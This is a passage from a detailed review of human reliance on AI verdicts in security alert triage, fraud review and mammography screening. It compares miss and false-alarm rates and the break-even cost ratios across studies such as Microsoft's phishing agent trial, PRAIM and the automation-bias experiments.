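Bono concludes instead that if analysts tend to agree with "not malicious" verdicts anyway, the agent might as well close those emails without showing them to analysts. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent already resolves alerts that it judges to be false alarms and leaves the others open for an analyst. A preview version does the same for some identity and cloud alerts, which the trial did not cover.

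Whether an agent should close the emails it clears depends on how much a miss costs relative to a false alarm. Bono reports average results for an agent that catches 80% of attacks and is right in 80% of its "malicious" verdicts, which he says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements. Analysts working by hand caught 79% of attacks, and 42% of their "malicious" verdicts were right. When the agent closed the emails it had cleared and analysts judged the rest, 70% of attacks were caught and 88% of "malicious" verdicts were right.

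Suppose 20 of every 100 emails are attacks. Working by hand then produces 4.2 misses and 21.8 false alarms, while the agent's policy produces 6.0 misses and 1.9 false alarms. Working by hand avoids 1.8 misses but adds 19.9 false alarms, so it is better when a miss is more than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm.

That figure leaves out the analysts' time. Judging all 25 emails took about 57 minutes in the control arm, while judging only the five flagged ones would take about 14. If a false alarm creates half an hour of work, counting the analysts' time raises the break-even ratio to about 14:1.

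The break-even ratio is also very uncertain because the difference in hit rates was not statistically significant. After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono estimates the difference at 4 percentage points instead of 9, which would put the break-even ratio near 25:1. The agent's policy leads to smaller losses at every ratio if there is no real difference in hit rates, or if the agent is as accurate as it was on the original emails. But those emails included only 11 attacks, and an agent that misses one attack in five would catch all 11 about 9% of the time.

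There is a third policy, which is to show analysts the verdicts and have them judge every email. The error rates in the earlier table allow a comparison per 100 emails, again with 20 attacks. (These rates imply a hit rate of 82% by hand instead of the reported average of 79%, so the numbers differ slightly from those above.)

| Policy | Misses | False alarms | Loss at 4:1 | Loss at 10:1 | Loss at 100:1 |
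|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI closes what it clears, analysts judge the rest | 5.9 | 2.2 | 26 | 61 | 594 |
| Analysts judge everything and see the verdicts | 3.8 | 12.8 | 28 | 50 | 389 |
| Analysts judge everything without an AI | 3.6 | 28.5 | 43 | 64 | 384 |

Although the analysts deferred to the agent, they still caught 54% of the attacks that it had wrongly cleared. Each attack caught this way took 67 minutes of reviewing and came with about five extra false alarms. Having analysts review the cleared emails is therefore worthwhile if a miss is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm, or seven times if review time is counted and a false alarm takes half an hour. Bono's recommendation suits the points used in the trial, but if a miss is ten times as bad, it is worse than letting analysts see everything.

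The case for closing cleared emails without review is stronger when attacks are rarer. About 12% of the emails in Microsoft's sample were malicious. At that rate, 2.7% of the emails the same agent clears would be attacks, instead of 5%. Reviewing them would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than about nine times as bad as a false alarm, not counting the time reviews take.

Microsoft's marketing claims more than the company's trial of its own product showed. In the trial, analysts identified 6.5 times as many attacks per minute of their time, assuming the agent makes no mistakes, and the share of attacks found rose from 79% to 88%. Pinkston (2025), in *Microsoft Ignite 2025*, which announced the agent's general availability, states that it "identified 6.5X more malicious alerts", without the "per minute". When the agent was 80% accurate and 20% of emails were malicious, analysts found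 3.1 times as many attacks per minute, but a smaller share of attacks on average than by hand. Pinkston also claims a 77% improvement in accuracy, but this refers to the F1 score, which combines the hit rate and the positive predictive value without accounting for the costs of misses and false alarms.

Other agents' miss rates vary so widely that no team can assume a figure for its own. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common designs for language-model agents on 1,247 network alerts, without human analysts. The designs missed between 40% and 70% of the 225 attack alerts, often because an agent searched for related activity, found nothing and took that as a reason to close the alert. A new design, in which a second agent challenges each proposed verdict and a third decides, missed 3.1%. But these alerts were easy to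 sort, because two detection rules produced 220 of the attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating everything from those two rules would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts.

Closing cases without review can be unsafe even when the miss rate is low. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent missed only 14 of 475 real attacks, or 2.9%. But it dismissed only 248 cases in total, so those 14 attacks made up 5.6% of its dismissals. If a miss costs more than about 17 times as much as a false alarm, investigating all 248 cases would be cheaper than closing them.

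### Fraud analysts scored by the money they lose

Two experiments with the same three professional fraud analysts show how much the choice of measure matters. An online retailer's software gives each purchase a fraud score, approves purchases with low scores, rejects those with high scores and sends the rest to human analysts.

In the first, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), half of the purchases were fraudulent and all errors counted equally. When the analysts saw the fraud score as well as the purchase details, their average decision time fell from 60 to 45 seconds, and their accuracy fell from 62% to 51%. They also caught less of the fraud (25% instead of 36%), but the difference was not significant.

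*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions. Fraud made up 15% of the purchases, as it does in the retailer's real queue, and the analysts could pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague. Most importantly, the researchers measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions.

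They set the cost of a missed fraud at three times the value of the purchase, to cover the lost goods, the card companies' charges and the risk of attracting more fraud. They set the cost of blocking an honest purchase at 0.8 times its value, based on a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing a customer whose future purchases are worth three times as much. For purchases of equal value, a missed fraud therefore costs 3.75 times as much as a false alarm, and a purchase should be blocked when the probability of fraud is above 21%.

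The analysts judged 500 purchases in each condition. In some conditions they also saw the six details that had most influenced the score. TreeSHAP and LIME are two methods for finding those details.

| Analysts saw | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Honest purchases blocked | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 8.9% |
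| Details, score and TreeSHAP reasons | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 9.7% |
| Details, score and LIME reasons | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 11.6% |

This time the score made the analysts significantly more accurate but did not significantly reduce the money lost. They blocked fewer honest purchases and caught about the same share of fraud, so they improved only on the cheaper error. With the LIME reasons, they had both the highest accuracy and the highest losses of any condition. The differences in losses could all be due to chance, even when Amarasinghe and colleagues varied the cost of a missed fraud from one to six times the purchase value.

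The score also cut the average decision time from 79 to 51 seconds, mostly because analysts referred fewer cases to a colleague. The researchers added ten minutes for each referred case, and the share of these cases fell from 5.9% to 2.2%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. The analysts also said they were sure of their decision twice as often (24% of the time, up from 12%), although they caught hardly any more fraud.

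These experiments don't show how analysts respond to a clear "harmless" verdict, because the retailer's software had already approved the purchases with low scores and the analysts saw only cases where the model was unsure. The analysts also went through the conditions in the same order, first details, then the score, then reasons, so practice may explain some of the changes. With only three analysts, the results may not hold for others.

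### An AI companion in daily use

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, studied real alerts rather than a trial, where analysts know they are being tested. The setting was a university's security operations centre, where most of the analysts are students. The researchers built an AI companion that searches the logs, looks up suspicious addresses and drafts a report with a verdict. An analyst then decides how to close the case. Between late April and the end of July 2026, six analysts used the companion on 108 cases they chose themselves.

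The table compares the two verdicts on each case, with counts worked out from the paper's totals.

| Companion's draft verdict | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 cases) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

In all seven outright disagreements, the companion's verdict was "malicious" and the analyst closed the case as benign. Banstola and colleagues found a clear mistake by the companion in only one of them and consider the other six judgment calls. In four of those six, the firewall had already blocked the traffic.

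The analysts accepted all 38 of the AI's "benign" verdicts. All 38 cases may have been harmless, or the analysts may have deferred to these verdicts, as analysts often did in the phishing trial. Nobody independently established which cases were harmless, so we cannot use the study to count misses or tell which explanation is right.

The analysts' other changes also tended towards less action. They deleted the companion's recommended action in 34 cases and never added one. In 26 cases they removed its statement of uncertainty, so a colleague reading the closed case later would not see it. Some of this reflected local knowledge. Of the 26 uncertain cases that analysts closed as benign, 15 involved the same alert about a tunnelling service, which is ordinary on a network where students run their own devices.

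The analysts used the companion more after it began showing evidence they could check. In the first four weeks, they used it on only three cases, and at least one analyst repeated its searches by hand. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages where the companion had found its information. In the last four weeks, analysts used it on 48% of all cases. The researchers made other changes during the same period, so the screenshots may not explain the whole increase, and wider use does not mean fewer misses.

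Trust may also depend on how a tool performs at first. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) describes a simulated triage task in which people who received a misleading recommendation early kept overriding the AI even after it improved. Participants also accepted confidently worded recommendations more readily than hedged ones. But the paper doesn't report the number of participants, statistical tests or error costs, and some participants were not professional analysts. It also states that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how only some of them could have met an early error. These observations are reasonable ideas to test, but they don't show whether confident wording makes analysts miss more attacks.

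## Do AI marks on medical scans cause readers to miss unmarked cancers?

Analysts in the phishing trial saw an explicit "not malicious" verdict, but software for medical scans often reassures readers less directly. Computer-aided detection (CAD) draws a box around any region that looks suspicious, and readers may assume that a scan without boxes is healthy. In several small studies, professional readers using CAD missed more of the cancers it had failed to mark than readers without it did. Experiments with students suggest that changing when the marks appear can reduce misses, but it is unclear whether this helps with unmarked cancers.

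Misses in cancer screening are harmful, and they are also likely, because fewer than 1% of screening mammograms show a cancer and people miss rare targets more often, as in Sawyer and Hancock's phishing experiment. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a laboratory search in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. When researchers slipped mammograms with known cancers into trained readers' clinical work, the readers also missed 30% of them. One explanation is that people who rarely find a target stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one.

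### When should the marks appear?

Kunar tested three ways of showing the marks, in two experiments with 20 students each. The students' only training in reading mammograms was a short session on what the cancers looked like. Each student judged 1,000 mammograms under each of two displays, and 100 of every 1,000 contained a cancer. Of these 100, 60 had a red box in the right place, 20 had one in the wrong place and 20 had none. A quarter of the 900 healthy scans also had a box.

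With these proportions, the chance of cancer was 26% on a scan with a box and 2.9% on a scan without one. Someone who relied only on the boxes should dismiss every unmarked scan unless a miss is more than about 34 times as bad as a false alarm. But the students could also search the scans, and a missing box might make them search less carefully.

| Experiment | When the marks appeared | Cancers missed | False alarms |
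|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | automatically, with the scan | 26% | 30% |
| 1 | on request, after a first answer | 32% | 17% |
| 2 | automatically, with the scan | 29% | no significant difference |
| 2 | always, after a first answer ("confirm") | 21% | no significant difference |

Students who could choose whether to see the marks asked for them on 34% of scans, which helps explain why they missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than readers did when the marks appeared automatically. If the percentages apply across all 1,000 scans, showing the marks automatically would prevent 6 misses and add 117 false alarms. That would be an improvement only if a miss were more than about 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

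The confirm display had the lowest miss rate, 21%, compared with 32% for marks on request. These rates come from different experiments, and Kunar had urged students in the second to take more time. The extra time probably doesn't explain the gap, because students who saw the marks automatically missed slightly more cancers in the second experiment than in the first.

The benefit of the confirm display may be smaller than it looks. Kunar's statistical test weighted correctly marked, wrongly marked and unmarked cancers equally, although 60% of the cancers were correctly marked. Students missed 11% of correctly marked cancers with the confirm display and 6% with automatic marks. If the overall percentages are weighted the same way, students missed about 17 of every 100 cancers with the confirm display and 20 with automatic marks.

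The improvement also came from scans with a box in the wrong place. For cancers with no box, neither experiment found a significant difference between displays. Students only had to say whether a cancer was present, so someone who mistook the wrongly marked area for a cancer still scored a hit. In a clinic, a radiologist who made the same mistake might order further tests on the wrong part of the breast. Kunar thinks students took the late box as a sign that they had overlooked something.

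Neither experiment included a condition without marks. For that comparison, Kunar cites a 2017 study she ran with colleagues, also with untrained participants. Participants found more cancers with correct marks than with no software, but they missed more when the software marked the wrong place or nothing at all.

Reading the scan before seeing the marks may also have a drawback. Du-Crow and colleagues tracked readers' eyes and found that people who expected marks to appear later covered less of the image in their first search than people who expected none. This could affect ordinary practice, because US rules require radiologists to read the image unaided before they turn on CAD.

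### Telling readers that the software fails

If marks make people careless, warning them that the marks can be wrong might help. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) reports three experiments, each with 40 people who were not radiologists. In each experiment, half the participants read instructions that stressed the marks' benefits, and half read instructions that stressed their failings.

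In the first experiment, the critical instructions said that an incorrect mark was likely to make people miss a cancer. This mild warning had no significant effect on misses or false alarms. In the other two experiments, the critical instructions said that the marks were often wrong and told people to ignore them. The table compares people who got these instructions with people who heard about the benefits of the marks and were told to use them.

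| Effect of the strong warning | Cancer in 50% of scans | Cancer in 10% of scans |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, box in the wrong place | fewer | no significant change |
| Misses, no box | no significant change | no significant change |
| False alarms on healthy scans with a box | fewer | fewer |
| Sensitivity (d′) overall | higher | higher |
| Criterion overall | no significant change | stricter |

The warning therefore improved people's sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell cancer from its absence, and did not just shift their criterion for reporting it. But the stricter criterion at the lower base rate suits screening poorly, because cancers are rarer still there and misses matter most. People made fewer false alarms but missed about as many cancers as before.

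The evidence for fewer misses at 50% is also thin (p = .04, with 20 people in each group). No group read neutral instructions, so some of the difference could be because people who read praise for the marks followed them too closely. Kunar and Watson also combined a fact about the software with an order to ignore it, so the experiments can't show whether the fact alone would have helped. A hospital that has paid for such software is unlikely to tell its radiologists to ignore it.

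### Radiologists given wrong results

Radiologists can also be misled, even though they know far more than these students about what a cancer looks like. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) cites an older mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues. When the software failed to mark a cancer, readers who used it reported the cancer 21% of the time, compared with 46% for readers without it.

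Bernstein and colleagues then varied how an AI result appeared. They asked radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. In three of the sessions, the radiologists saw "normal" or "abnormal" labels that they believed came from an AI. The researchers had in fact chosen the labels and made 12 wrong, including "normal" labels on four cancers.

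| Session | Missed, of the four cancers labelled "normal" | Follow-up advised, of eight healthy patients labelled "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI label, kept in the patient's record | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI label, deleted afterwards | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI label kept, with a box on "abnormal" scans | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong labels increased both misses and false alarms, much as a wrong "not malicious" verdict made security analysts miss more attacks. Adding boxes to the scans labeled "abnormal" cut misses on those labeled "normal" from 33.0% to 20.7%. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved the radiologists effort on marked scans and left them more attention for the rest. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already read every image three times. The analysis included only five radiologists, so each miss rate is based on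 20 readings.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial AI system with ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They judged 60 mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with the AI. The AI had failed to mark 14 of the cancers. The typical reader found 71% of those (ten) when working alone and 39% (five or six) with the AI. With the AI, readers also looked at fewer points per second on those scans (0.44 compared with 0.47). The researchers took this as a sign of reduced search effort, according to *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026). A 6% drop in eye movements seems too small to explain the whole effect, so readers may also have seen some of these cancers and dismissed them.

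On 14 healthy scans that the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly passed 39% with the AI and 21% without it. If readers had simply followed the marks, this figure should have fallen with the AI. They may have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would also raise misses on the unmarked cancers. Every reader worked without the AI first, so the study cannot separate such a shift from the effect of the AI.

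The scores beside the marks may also have reassured readers. The system marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy scan with two marks scored 35 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on it without the AI, but only two did after seeing these low scores. Low scores could lead readers to dismiss a cancer in the same way.

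Two other studies show how persuasive a wrong result can be:

- Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, the most experienced group rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. These ratings have several levels, so a wrong answer was not always a missed cancer.
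- *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* showed participants a heatmap of the regions that had influenced an AI, followed by its verdict and a confidence score. Participants became more accurate when the AI was right. But on one diseased scan, the AI gave the wrong verdict with 99.3% confidence. If that score were calibrated, dismissing the scan would be the cheaper choice at any cost ratio up to about 142:1.

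Readers do not always defer to the AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that when the first opinion on a scan was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of correcting it if it came from an AI rather than a person. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly found. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes cancers for which human readers overruled the AI's recommendation to recall the patient, although the AI had marked the right place in about half of them. The paper suggests showing a confidence score for each marked region. Such scores might not be enough, because the 227 radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities for chest X-rays were no more accurate on average.

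The harm from unmarked cancers also depends on how many the software leaves unmarked. In the British study, it left 14 of 40 unmarked, because the researchers had deliberately included many of its failures. If a system left 10 of every 100 cancers unmarked, and readers' detection of those fell by 32 percentage points, readers would miss about three more cancers per 100. They could still find more cancers overall if the marks helped them find more than three additional cancers among the other 90.

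Cancers also make up a far larger share of scans in reader studies than in real screening. In an editorial quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe puts the screening share at about 0.4% in North America. He also asks how software that removes some healthy scans affects readers' sense of how common cancer is among the rest.

### A warning only for dismissed scans

Software can also use its marks to prompt a reader to reconsider before dismissing a scan. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system in PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either found something suspicious, a group of radiologists decided whether to recall her.

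The AI tagged 57% of scans as "normal" in the list of cases. It also classified about 1.5% as highly suspicious, but radiologists saw this only if they judged the scan harmless. A warning called the "safety net" then appeared with the suspicious region marked, and the radiologist could change the decision or keep it.

The warning never appears when a radiologist wants to recall a woman, which suits a situation where misses do more harm than false alarms. Showing warnings for recalls as well would prevent some needless tests, but it would also lead radiologists to drop some correct recalls. By the time the warning appears, the radiologist has already searched the scan alone, as Kunar's students did with the confirm display.

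| Safety net in the AI group (260,739 women) | Number |
|---|---|
| Warnings shown | 2,233 |
| Warnings accepted | 1,077 |
| Women recalled as a result | 541 |
| Cancers diagnosed | 204 |

The accepted warnings led to 337 recalls that found no cancer, or fewer than two for each cancer found. Such recalls are worthwhile if a missed cancer is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a needless recall. Only 142 of the 204 cancers were invasive. Most of the others were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early form that might never have become dangerous. Counting only the invasive cancers raises the threshold to 2.8 times, which is still low.

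Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 warnings, and nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer. The 204 known cancers account for 9.1% of all warnings shown. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, recalling every woman whose scan set off a warning would therefore do about as much good as harm. Any cancers among the rejected warnings would strengthen the case for recalling them all.

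Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers "would have been missed otherwise". That probably overstates the benefit, because the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

### What PRAIM can and cannot isolate

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, while recalling about the same share of women. But radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use the AI. Some used it for scans tagged "normal" and their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 with the AI and 6.0 without it, so more than half of the estimated benefit comes from the adjustment. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for which radiologists read each scan and whether the AI had tagged it, and several checks gave similar results. They could not rule out that other reasons for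 the radiologists' choices affected the comparison.

Even a perfect adjustment would give only the combined effect of the tags and the warnings, because radiologists always received them together. The two could have opposite effects. Radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on a scan tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor a warning, and the shorter look could lead them to miss more cancers in the tagged scans.

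The study's counts allow a rough test of this. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans tagged normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the comparison group, radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 scans that the software also classified as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. At that rate, the AI group would have found about 36, so the tags might have caused up to 16 misses. The difference is on the edge of what chance could produce, and self-selection could also explain it. Radiologists in the AI group recalled a slightly larger share of the women whose scans were classified as normal (1.2% compared with 1.1%), which we would not expect if they were reading those scans less carefully. Sixteen extra misses would also be far fewer than the 204 cancers found after a warning.

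These counts leave out cancers that nobody found. Some of those cancers will appear before a woman's next screening, and researchers use these "interval cancers" to estimate misses. Interval-cancer results are already available from MASAI, a Swedish trial that used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each scan. HealthDay (2026) reports that among 105,934 randomly assigned women, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 with standard double reading. This is good evidence that a screening programme can use AI without missing more cancers overall, but it does not show which part of the display helped or harmed.

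### The personal cost of overruling an AI

Radiologists may also worry about being sued. Jurors may judge them differently for missing a cancer if the software marked it, even though the harm to the patient is the same. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that in an experiment with more than 1,300 participants, people considered a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it.

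Whether a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result also affects how jurors judge a miss. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who overlooked a brain bleed that an AI had flagged, and whose patient then suffered brain damage. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% if the radiologist had read it both before and after. Earlier work by the same team found that jurors were also more lenient if the radiologist had agreed with the AI, or if the jurors learned how often the AI was wrong.

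These reactions could lead radiologists to use different thresholds for marked and unmarked scans. Suppose a miss does 10 times as much harm to any patient as a false alarm, so that follow-up is warranted when the chance of disease is above 9.1%. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm for the radiologist personally when the AI has flagged the scan, but only 5 times as bad when it has not, the radiologist's own thresholds are 4.8% and 16.7%. A radiologist who used them would order needless tests for marked scans with a 4.8% to 9.1% chance of disease, and would dismiss unmarked scans that warranted follow-up because the chance was between 9.1% and 16.7%.

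Bernstein and colleagues found a hint of this pressure. Radiologists followed wrong "abnormal" labels slightly more often when they believed the hospital would keep the AI's result (86.0% vs. 80.5%), although the experiment carried no risk of a real lawsuit. The pressure may also vary between countries. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that the earlier experiments tested American lay jurors, while in some legal systems court-appointed experts determine whether a doctor is liable.

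## Does building the error costs into the display reduce misses?

Most of the displays in these experiments left people to decide how much weight to give a miss, and they usually gave it too little. An interface could do this weighting for them. Chowdhury and Tanvir proposed one for security alerts in January 2026, and it cut misses by at least 90% in their simulation. But no analysts took part, and the gain follows from the escalation thresholds the researchers assumed. Experiments that showed costs to real people have found smaller and less consistent benefits.

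### Three interfaces without analysts

The proposed "aligned" interface shows a calibrated probability that the alert is an attack, a label for how uncertain that probability is, and a recommendation to escalate or close. The recommendation depends on the cost ratio, so at 10:1 the interface recommends escalating any alert with a probability of at least 9.1%. Chowdhury and Tanvir compared the aligned interface with a baseline that shows only the model's verdict, and with a "misaligned" interface that shows the model's uncalibrated probability.

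The study used UNSW-NB15, a public set of network records that mixes normal activity with nine types of synthetic attack, and treated each record as one alert. Two standard models scored the records: a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. At each interface, a fixed rule made the decisions in place of an analyst.

| Model | Interface | Escalates at | Misses | False alarms | Loss at 10:1 |
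|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Baseline | 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| | Misaligned | 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| | Aligned | 9.1% | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Baseline | 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| | Misaligned | 70% | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| | Aligned | 9.1% | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

Each interface's display affects these numbers only through the rule assigned to it. The simulation shows that at 10:1, a threshold of 9.1% loses less on these records than one of 50% or 70%, as the formula predicts. It doesn't show that seeing a raw probability makes analysts use a 70% threshold. Chowdhury and Tanvir say that this threshold reflects how cautious analysts behave, but they give no measurements. In the road-salting experiment, students named cut-offs that averaged 31% when they saw a probability.

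We also can't tell from the simulation how much the calibration contributed. Its aligned rule uses calibrated probabilities as well as a lower threshold, and no condition applied the 9.1% threshold to the raw scores.

The paper's discussion describes the misaligned interface as worse than the baseline, but with the random forest its total error cost was slightly lower. Raising the threshold from 50% to 70% added 109 misses and removed 4,353 false alarms, which is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 40 times as bad as a false alarm. That means 98% of the records that the forest scored between 50% and 70% were harmless, which is strange because 82% of the additional records that the aligned rule escalated were attacks, and most of these should have had lower raw scores. Either the forest ranked these records badly or there is a mistake in the counts.

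### Escalating everything

Someone who escalated every record would miss nothing and raise one false alarm for each harmless record. The test set has 82,332 records, according to the dataset's official page at UNSW, the Australian university that created it, and *Feasibility of Supervised Machine Learning for Cloud Security* (2018) counts 37,000 of them as harmless. Escalating the whole test set would therefore give an error cost of 37,000, which is lower than the logistic regression's 43,256 with the aligned interface. The random forest's error cost of 18,777 is about half that of escalating everything.

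This comparison depends on which file Chowdhury and Tanvir used. They write that they used the test set, but they don't give the number of records. The training and test files seem to have swapped names in some copies of the dataset. In wwydmanski's *UNSW-NB15*, a copy on Hugging Face, the "test" file is about twice the size of the "train" file. If the simulation used the larger set, escalating everything would cost 56,000, and the aligned logistic regression would reduce that by 23%.

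The error counts fit the larger set better. On the smaller set, the baseline random forest would have been right about 52% of the time, compared with 55% for calling every record an attack. On the larger set, the forest would have been right 78% of the time, compared with 68% for calling every record an attack. But with either model and either set, escalating every record would achieve at least 86% of the saving that the aligned interface made over the baseline.

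Escalating everything does well because more than half of the records are attacks. In a queue where one alert in a hundred is an attack, the ranking would reverse. If the logistic regression kept its error rates from the smaller set, the losses per 10,000 alerts would be about 5,500 with the aligned rule, 4,000 with the baseline and 3,200 with the misaligned rule. Closing everything would lose 1,000. The order is the same for the random forest and for the larger set.

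The threshold formula still holds in that queue, but scores calibrated on records that are mostly attacks overstate the chance of an attack there. With Elkan's correction for the base rate, an alert would need an original score of at least 92% for its real chance of being an attack to reach 9.1%. An organisation that installed the aligned interface without recalibrating the model on its own alerts would overwhelm its analysts with false alarms.

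### An uncertainty label in the wrong place

The aligned interface labels an alert "high uncertainty" if its calibrated probability is between 45% and 55%, "medium" if it is up to ten points outside that range, and "low uncertainty" otherwise. As a safety rule, the interface recommends escalating any high-uncertainty alert that falls below the threshold.

When a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the safety rule has no effect, because every alert in the 45% to 55% band is far above the 9.1% threshold. The rule could matter only if a miss were less than about 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. Chowdhury and Tanvir report that the aligned interface also had the lowest loss of the three at ratios from 5:1 to 20:1, but the safety rule did not contribute to those results either.

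The labels could also mislead people. At 10:1, the choice is closest for an alert with a 9% chance of being an attack, yet the interface would label both that alert and the login alert, at 30%, "low uncertainty". It would label an alert at 50% "high uncertainty", although escalating it is an easy decision. An analyst who saw "10%, low uncertainty" might well take that as a reason to close the alert, even if the interface recommended escalating it. The labels describe doubt about whether an alert is an attack, but the analyst needs to know how close the decision is, which bands centred on the escalation threshold would show.

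### Costs in front of real people

The decision aid in the road-salting experiments is the closest test of a recommendation based on costs. LeClerc's instructions told students that the aid took account of the latest forecast, its uncertainty and the costs of salting or not salting. But the advice alone did not significantly change their decisions, and with a probability added, they still skipped salting on most nights just above the threshold.

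The simulated analyst, by contrast, follows every recommendation. If real analysts closed one in ten of the alerts that the random forest recommended escalating, regardless of which were attacks, misses on the smaller test set would rise from 77 to about 4,600, and the loss would more than triple.

Loan specialists did benefit from a message with a cut-off derived from their payoffs, but in that experiment both errors cost the same.

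A display can also show how much is at stake in each case. Britain's weather service, the Met Office, has done this since 2011 with a grid that combines the likelihood of severe weather with the harm it would do. The grid determines the warning's colour, which is the main message to the public. Mu, Kaplan and Dankers (2018), in *Decision Making With Risk-Based Weather Warnings*, tested how much of this information people need.

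In the experiment, 341 University of Exeter students each played 60 rounds. In each round, a student could pay 500 tokens to move goods into a warehouse or leave them exposed to a possible storm. The screen always listed the damage from each of four storm levels, ranging from 300 to 1,800 tokens. But only one group saw which level was forecast and how likely it was, on a four-step scale. The students had to learn from experience that the steps meant 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.

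| Students saw | Expected tokens per round | Best choice, given what they saw |
|---|---|---|
| Warning colour | 1,520 | 80.1% |
| Colour and the grid, without the storm's position | 1,515 | 78.8% |
| The storm's position on the grid | 1,541 | 82.9% |

The students who saw the storm's position did significantly better than both other groups, and came within 20 tokens of the best possible average of 1,561. Seeing the grid without the position made no significant difference. Storms shown in the same colour can differ enough to reverse the decision. In some rounds, a level 2 storm would do 400 tokens of damage and a level 3 storm 1,600. At a 40% chance, the expected damage is 160 tokens for the level 2 storm and 640 for the level 3 storm, so paying 500 tokens for protection is worthwhile only against the level 3 storm.

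The red warnings also give some direct evidence on misses, because moving the goods was always the better choice after one, so every mistake was a failure to protect them. Students who knew the storm's position made significantly fewer of these mistakes, although all groups made few (about 5% on average). After amber warnings, knowing the position helped students, but they didn't make full use of it. They chose correctly more often than the others when Mu and colleagues judged everyone by the full information, but less often when they judged each group only by what it had seen.

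The costs of a miss and a false alarm were much closer for these storms than they are for security alerts. Failing to protect against the worst storm cost at most 2.6 times as much as protecting needlessly, and protection was never worth buying at a 20% chance. The experiment therefore can't show whether seeing the stakes would persuade people to act on a 10% chance of something very costly. The better-informed group also saw both the likelihood and the level, so the effect of the stakes alone is unknown. The incentive was weak too, since the difference of 21 tokens a round was worth about five pence in final pay.

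Describing the harm in words may not be enough to change what people do. *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* reports a field experiment during potentially dangerous weather. Warnings that described the likely impacts changed people's behaviour no more than warnings that described only the weather, such as the wind speed. People responded more when the warning came closer to the event. However, a description of the damage isn't enough for people to work out the probability at which they should act, and this experiment did not test a stated cost or threshold.

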